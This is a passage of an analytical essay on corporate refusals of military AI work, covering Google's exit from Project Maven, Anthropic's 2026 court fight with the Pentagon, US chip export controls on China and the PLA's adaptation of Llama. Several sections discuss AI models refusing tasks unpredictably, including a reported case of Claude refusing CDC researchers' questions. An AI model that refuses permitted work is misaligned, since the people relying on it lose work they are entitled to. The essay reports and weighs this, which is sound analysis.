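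Google did not announce its part in the project. The technology news site Gizmodo revealed it in March 2018, and the *New York Times* later published emails in which a senior Google scientist urged colleagues not to mention AI when discussing the contract publicly. Managers told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails put it at $15 million, possibly rising to $250 million.

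In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 of the company's roughly 85,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

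Six days later Pichai published AI principles, which said Google would not develop AI for weapons or for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. They also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses contrary to international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. That October Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

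### Maven without Google

Other companies took over. In March 2019, *The Intercept* reported that Anduril, a new defence company, was working on Maven. That December, *Business Insider* reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, had picked up the work Google left. Amazon and Microsoft also took part, but few people knew how much they were paid until 2021, when the former Google researcher Jack Poulson searched procurement records and found subcontracts worth about $50 million.

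Maven grew from a tool for watching drone video into a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose targets. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

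Google's departure does not explain this growth. Palantir's platform does much more than the software Google helped with, so the two contracts are hard to compare. The war in Ukraine and better AI also gave the Pentagon ample reason to buy more. But Google's refusal did not stop Maven, and no public evidence shows that it caused a long delay. The work went to companies that had sought military customers from the start, as one would expect from Ralph Merkle's argument about responsible parties. Public attention faded even though Maven was becoming more important.

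Google's restraint did not last. In 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law in the new principles, but it no longer excluded any type of military work by name.

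### The limits Anthropic kept

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest first-hand account of the Anthropic dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision.

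These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform through which Pentagon staff use commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also believed that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

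On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop federal agencies and military contractors from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

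Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the armed forces. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws that let officials keep risky products out of government systems. One designation applied to national security systems and the other more broadly to the Pentagon's supply chain.

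The extent of Anthropic's limits remains in dispute. In an interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. But *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an account of the later appeal ruling by the conservative outlet RedState, reports that Anthropic had allowed Claude to be used for weapons development. The undisputed facts in California support a narrower reading of the limits than Michael's.

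### Two arguments about reliability

The Pentagon argues that a commander must know whether a tool will work before relying on it in battle. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict when a model will refuse. If Claude refused during an operation, people could die. A contractual limit creates a related problem, because someone must decide, perhaps during an attack, whether a particular use counts as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

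He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState, press reports in Anthropic's court filings identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The Pentagon therefore feared that the company might object again or supply a new version of Claude that refused more tasks. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is dangerous even if the supplier means no harm. It wants officials who answer to the president and the public to make decisions about war.

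Anthropic also argues that current models make too many mistakes to choose whom to kill, so a model that always obeyed could be more dangerous than one that sometimes refused. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and before the designation he told the Pentagon that he did not object to the one Michael cited. The company also showed that it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Officials and cloud companies tested every new version before using it.

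The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retreated from its early claims. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers accepted that Anthropic didn't have the access to do this and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They relied instead on the danger of a harmful update and on their distrust of the company.

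Sudden refusals are a reasonable concern, but any commercial model can produce them, and deleting two contract clauses would not remove refusals caused by training. The question of who interprets a limit is more specific to Anthropic. A buyer who finds a limit unworkable can choose another supplier, and both Anthropic and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. The designation went further and stopped contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

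### Why the two rulings differ

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The laws have similar wording, and the courts disagreed about the facts as well.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
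| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She blocked Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security, only days before he called the company a threat. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

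Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is a way of manipulating it, whatever the developer's motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations and found no link to Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

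According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Steptoe reports that Henderson, who dissented, thought the law, like the one in the California case, required a malicious intent that Anthropic did not have. The refusals are weak evidence about the military version of Claude. In the only such incident Judge Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

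The majority's reading could apply to many other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that this one will, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, while other agencies may use Claude.

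### Who replaced Claude, and on what terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It published part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety software and keep its engineers involved. In an internal memo that appears in the California court's record, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater".

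OpenAI's clauses cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits but leave the Pentagon more freedom. Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons but requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials can rewrite this policy, which might loosen the contract's limit on autonomous weapons.

Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline, according to *Axios*. *The Information* reported that Google followed in April with an agreement for "any lawful government purpose". Under its reported terms, the agreement is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations. Google went ahead although more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work. A much larger protest had persuaded the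 company to withdraw in 2018.

The change took just over seven months. In September, Michael said that about 90% of classified work, including all work on Maven, had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. On 5 October, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using all Anthropic products.

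But other people told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, thought the slow removal showed how hard it is to replace a model built into a larger system. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reports that Palantir's technology chief later said the switch had not hampered operations. Palantir runs Maven and sells it to the Pentagon, so he had an interest in saying this.

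### Did refusal reduce military AI?

Changing suppliers does not by itself change how much AI the military uses. If officers ask ChatGPT instead of Claude to summarise drone footage, work moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, but the armed forces use about as much AI as before. Google's withdrawal in 2018 had much the same effect. Neither company's refusal is known to have reduced the military's total use of AI.

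Military use of AI has probably grown since Anthropic's refusal. *Nextgov* reported in July 2026 that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users, and the Pentagon now uses several advanced models on classified systems instead of relying on one. Michael called that reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. The dispute may have sped up the change. But the Pentagon had already hired all four developers in July 2025, and the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, gave it another reason to use more AI.

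Suppliers' limits on military use became weaker, but not because Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth had ordered the clause for every supplier seven weeks before negotiations failed. If Anthropic had accepted it, the Pentagon would have had Claude without the limits as well as competing models. The refusal kept one of the best models of the time out of two kinds of use. Nobody outside the government knows whether officials now use another company's model for either one.

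For the same reason, it is hard to say whether refusal delayed anything. If Anthropic is right that current models are too unreliable for autonomous killing, a cautious army would have waited anyway. The refusal might matter more once models improve, if Claude is then clearly better than the alternatives or other developers refuse too. In February, several hundred Google employees and dozens at OpenAI tried to bring about a joint refusal by signing a letter that asked their employers to keep the same two limits. Even a joint refusal might not have held, because Hegseth had already threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

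The two refusals had opposite effects on public debate. Maven received much less attention after Google left, and Amazon's and Microsoft's subcontracts did not become public for years. Anthropic's lawsuits made public the company's emails with the Pentagon, its contractual limits and an internal Pentagon memorandum, all of which would normally have stayed private. The attention could still fade now that other companies do the work.

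### Influence on contracts, laws and other companies

Anthropic's competitors included weaker versions of its limits in their contracts. The 2018 protest may have had a similar influence on the Pentagon. That summer, Pentagon leaders asked an advisory board to draft ethical principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted them in 2020. The principles required people to remain responsible for AI systems and to be able to switch them off if they behaved in unintended ways. But the principles were Pentagon policy, and another administration could give them less weight. In his order of January 2026, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

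Legislation would be more durable and would apply no matter which company supplied the model. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a bill to limit the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions another Senate bill, on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to the lack of rules, but the proposed bills would not restrict anyone until Congress passed them.

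The punishment may discourage other companies from refusing. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It could afford to resist because most of its customers are civilian. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that relied on defence contracts might not survive the same treatment. Fear of designation could leave the Pentagon with suppliers that never object, even if they privately share Anthropic's concerns.

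### What AI professionals think of military work

Workers can also refuse military work by protesting, resigning or never applying for a job. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. But people who sign letters or resign are not a representative sample, and the best-known surveys date from soon after the Maven protest.

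In 2019 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry. About a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and the rest were neutral or positive. Respondents were more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work. Interesting problems and resources they could not get elsewhere attracted many of them, while unease about how the Pentagon would use their work discouraged others.

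In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Anthropic drew a similar distinction when it allowed most military uses but refused autonomous killing.

These answers suggest that a company with narrow limits can still recruit people for most military work, while one that builds autonomous weapons will have fewer candidates. But an army does not need most AI professionals, and Anduril and Palantir have found enough people willing to work for them. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and the removal of Google's weapons pledge. Nobody seems to have surveyed a comparable sample since the Pentagon designated Anthropic.

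## American chip controls and Chinese AI

The American government has tried to hold back AI across all of China, whereas Google and Anthropic each declined to do certain things for one customer. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the best AI chips to every buyer in China, largely to keep them from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these export controls, has called such chips "critical for military advantage".

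The controls cover civilian organisations because the Chinese military buys from them. *Silicon Twist*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. But the military often bought finished AI systems instead of chips, from universities and private companies that also used American chips. CSET therefore doubted that controls on military buyers alone would be enough.

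### From chip sales to rented computing

The rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832.

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, and later the H800, a version of the H100 modified in the same way. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, so both chips then needed licences. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, about 15%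 of the H100's. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December rules as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and hinder its chip industry.

The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then let them resume in July. In December, President Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that the US government takes 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, or about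 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 2026. Some of them may have used the chips in other countries.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for" a Chinese company but did not expressly mention rented computing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers remotely.

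BIS tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) gave its purpose as preventing companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent will have access there to more than 12 million units of TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count together. The limit also applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review worked out how many Nvidia chips it takes to pass the limit:

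| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers with American headquarters. The new rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of some models. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the earlier rule.

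BIS now maintains that some of the rental business had been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier told companies that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. However the courts rule on BIS's claim, suppliers must now find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. American officials could therefore learn more about Chinese computing abroad.

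### Two predictions

Supporters of the controls expect a shortage of compute to slow Chinese military AI. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (CSET Emerging Technology Observatory, April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick write that commercial laboratories, rather than the government, seem to build China's most capable models. The PLA then adopts those models, so anything that slows the laboratories should slow the military too.

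Opponents predict that the controls will push Chinese developers towards the state and towards Chinese chips. They expect companies to smuggle the chips they cannot buy and keep them hidden, and the army to get priority if there is not enough compute for everyone. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, made part of this argument, though he had a commercial interest in selling chips. TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'* reports that in May 2025 he called the controls a failure that had given Chinese companies energy and government support.

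The two predictions can both be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would have had 100 units of compute without the controls and the army would have used 5. The controls leave the country with 40. If everyone's compute is cut by the same proportion, the army gets 2 units and its share stays at 5%. If the army gets priority, it still has 5 units and its share rises to 12.5%. In that case, the controls could slow the army only by making the civilian models it adopts worse.

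### What the PLA has tried to buy

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware in PLA purchase documents from 2023 to 2026. In July 2024 a PLA unit wanted 10 million hours of processor time on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Two months later another request was for a server with H20s to run simulations.

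The largest published count comes from WireScreen, a company that tracks Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 military and government purchase records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Requests continued after each new round of controls.

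The title of WireScreen's study overstates the evidence. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, which covers the study, notes that the records do not show whether restricted chips reached the military. A request may go unfilled, and a signed contract does not prove delivery. Nvidia told The Wire China that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". McFaul and Bresnick also say they cannot tell how much American hardware the PLA uses, and that many of the documents require Chinese technology.

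The study contains evidence for both predictions. Some tenders failed and suppliers ran short, so the controls delayed the army and cost it money. Its suppliers also became harder to trace, and some were shell companies with a single employee. Some military units sought Chinese-brand servers with American chips inside. The PLA's logistics force agreed to buy up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) of computing time from a commercial supplier in China, which customs officers cannot intercept. But all these buyers were already military, so the controls made them more secretive without bringing anyone new to the army's side.

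The numbers of chips involved are small. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Sixteen H100s amount to about 2% of the new limit on rented computing. Controls that leave China with hundreds of thousands of good chips are unlikely to stop the PLA from getting a few dozen. The controls would matter more directly if the PLA wanted to train very large models of its own, but there is little sign of that in the published requests.

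So the first prediction depends mostly on whether the controls slow Chinese companies. Some evidence suggests they do. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips, not money. According to research by Epoch AI, cited in The Wire China, developers used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024. This shows how much Chinese companies depended on foreign chips, but not how far the controls set them back. However, an army does not always need the newest model. Several of the PLA documents call for versions of DeepSeek that anyone can download.

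### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch combined two estimates of the total. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say had left lawful supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the amount each one sold. The combined estimate is uncertain mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch allows for anything from 20% to 90%.

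About nine-tenths of the allegedly diverted chips come from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that seems to have imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and that the company says its business is lawful.

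Other estimates are somewhat lower. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security put the total for 2024 at 140,000 chips, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Each falls within Epoch's range for the same period.

Smuggling on this scale probably serves mostly civilian buyers. Epoch mentions a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and in 2024 reporters found more than 70 dealers offering them on online marketplaces. Buyers and sellers need to hide the trade from American officials, but not from their own government or each other, so very little of it looks like a covert weapons programme.

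Companies' own models provide better evidence about which chips they used. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Traces of the pattern survive training. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that a research group, Unemployment Labs, found Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026. According to Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips*, the group had tested its method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time.

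The pattern identifies the chips that produced the first random numbers, which may not be the chips that did the training. It also cannot show where the chips were, and the companies may have rented them lawfully abroad. The group estimated that five training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, an average of 2,400 each, though it has little confidence in this number. If the estimate is roughly right, the new limit on rented computing, 334 B200s, is far below what such companies use. The limit will mainly affect civilian developers.

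Chinese factories cannot yet make enough chips to replace the restricted American ones. David Feith, who supports the controls, cites 2026 production estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They put American companies' output at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s and that of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, at 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much. But Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips since 2022 and that American officials approved H200 exports partly to slow that work, so Huang's argument evidently had some influence.

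### State direction

The Chinese government has taken more control over which chips companies buy. In 2025 customs officers began large-scale checks on imported American chips, and the internet regulator told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the Nvidia chips made for China, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Nvidian Kiinan markkinaosuus romahti 95 prosentista nollaan* (2025). When Washington approved H200 sales to China that December, Chinese ministries called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted and what for. Tom's Hardware reported that officials considered allowing imports only if companies also bought Chinese chips.

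This fits the prediction that developers would move closer to the state, but the timing complicates it, because Beijing discouraged chip purchases when Washington was allowing them again. Chinese officials were protecting Huawei and its domestic competitors, and might have done so whatever Washington decided. But four years of changing American rules had also given them a strong reason not to depend on Nvidia.

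None of these measures gave compute to the PLA. They favour Chinese suppliers over foreign ones, and the customers are still mostly commercial. It is plausible that the PLA gets priority for Huawei's chips, but there is no public record of who receives them, and the small purchases described above do not suggest that the PLA is taking many.

### Travel, publication and secrecy

Chinese AI researchers have become less free to travel. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips, as had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada in 2018. In March, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports came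 within weeks of DeepSeek's sudden fame. That fame probably explains the timing better than the chip controls, which were more than two years old.

The same companies kept publishing. DeepSeek described its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, and outsiders could examine all six models with Blackwell patterns because they are open-weight. A company can release a model and still hide which chips it used, and a company with smuggled chips has good reason to hide them.

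It is hard to say whether Chinese companies have become more secretive overall. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose, included DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time in 2025, so it has no earlier scores for them. The average score for all companies fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 that year, so if Chinese companies start to disclose less, American chip controls may not be the reason.

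Secrecy has increased most clearly in supercomputing. In 2015 Washington cut off the PLA's National University of Defense Technology from American processors. The next year a Chinese machine with Chinese-designed processors came first in the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest computers. After further American sanctions in 2019 and 2021, Chinese centres stopped submitting their best new machines, although foreign specialists believe that at least two of them were then as fast as any in the world. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's organisers, has linked this to the sanctions. Some of these centres had done military work all along, and the restrictions made Chinese supercomputer development more secret without making it more military.

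Public records have also become harder to use. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost access to parts of several Chinese databases. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that this was partly a response to American think tanks' studies of sensitive subjects such as military technology. If foreigners find fewer PLA documents, that would therefore be poor evidence that military AI work has declined.

### Military-civil fusion before 2022

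China was joining its civil and military industries long before BIS restricted AI chips. Hu Jintao, then the country's leader, adopted the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. His successor, Xi Jinping, made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to direct it. The policy encourages private companies to sell to the armed forces and encourages military and civilian institutions to share research. China's national AI plan of July 2017 applied the policy to AI. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identified 343 AI-related contracts in military purchase records from 2020.

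China was also trying to replace foreign chips before the controls. The government set up a large fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018. American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 made the effort more urgent, but they applied to one company.

The controls therefore cannot have started the militarisation of Chinese AI. To some extent, militarisation led to the controls, since American officials cited military-civil fusion as a reason for restricting the whole country. The controls could still have sped the policy up, but testing this would require figures for military contracts before and after October 2022, collected in the same way. The counts by CSET and WireScreen cover different records and measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one trend. Counting how often officials mention military-civil fusion would not help much either,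 since they seem to have used the phrase less as it attracted foreign attention.

### Share, amount and the missing figures

Both military and civilian AI work have grown in China, and nobody outside the country can say whether the military share has risen. If the People's Liberation Army (PLA) gets priority for scarce chips, the controls have given it a larger share of China's compute than it would otherwise have had. But no published figure gives the PLA's compute for any year, and its known requests are tiny compared with the country's total compute. No leading Chinese AI company is known to have turned to military work because it lost access to chips.

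Military AI in China was already growing before 2022 and has almost certainly grown since, though probably slightly less than it would have without the controls. The PLA has had some trouble getting chips, and the companies whose models it uses have had less compute than they wanted. But Huawei's progress may one day give both the PLA and civilian developers a supply of chips that Washington cannot interrupt. If that happens, the controls will have reduced military AI for some years and perhaps increased it later.

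The most direct evidence would be the PLA's compute by year, which probably only intelligence agencies have. Researchers could more easily compare how often military tenders for restricted chips failed before and after each new rule, using tenders for ordinary computers as a check. Records of who receives Huawei's chips would show whether the PLA gets priority.

The rule of November 2026 may provide a better test of whether developers turn to the military. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies of chips. Some Chinese developers rent a great deal of computing abroad, while others rely on chips at home. If those that rent abroad lose much of their compute, researchers could see whether they then take more military contracts and state money than the others do. Global News' *Trump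 administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry has called the rule economic coercion and promised to take "necessary measures". Any measures that applied to the whole industry would affect both groups, which could make the comparison less clear.

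## Openly released models in military use

Customs officers can stop a chip at a border, but anyone, including an army, can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. People who distrust secrecy see this as a protection. Jamais Cascio's argument for publishing powerful technologies implies that openness should keep governments and armies from having them to themselves. Since 2024, there has been public evidence of what armies do with open-weight models.

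### What Chinese researchers built with Llama

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 1 November 2024) reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models. Their system, ChatBIT, was meant to gather intelligence and answer questions on military subjects, and they hoped to use it later for planning, training and command decisions. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

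The researchers started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, describes a way of doing this with less computation, called low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. Both accounts call the starting model Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama.

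Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most models. But the dataset could be small because Meta had already trained Llama on about a trillion tokens, and the researchers only had to add military knowledge.
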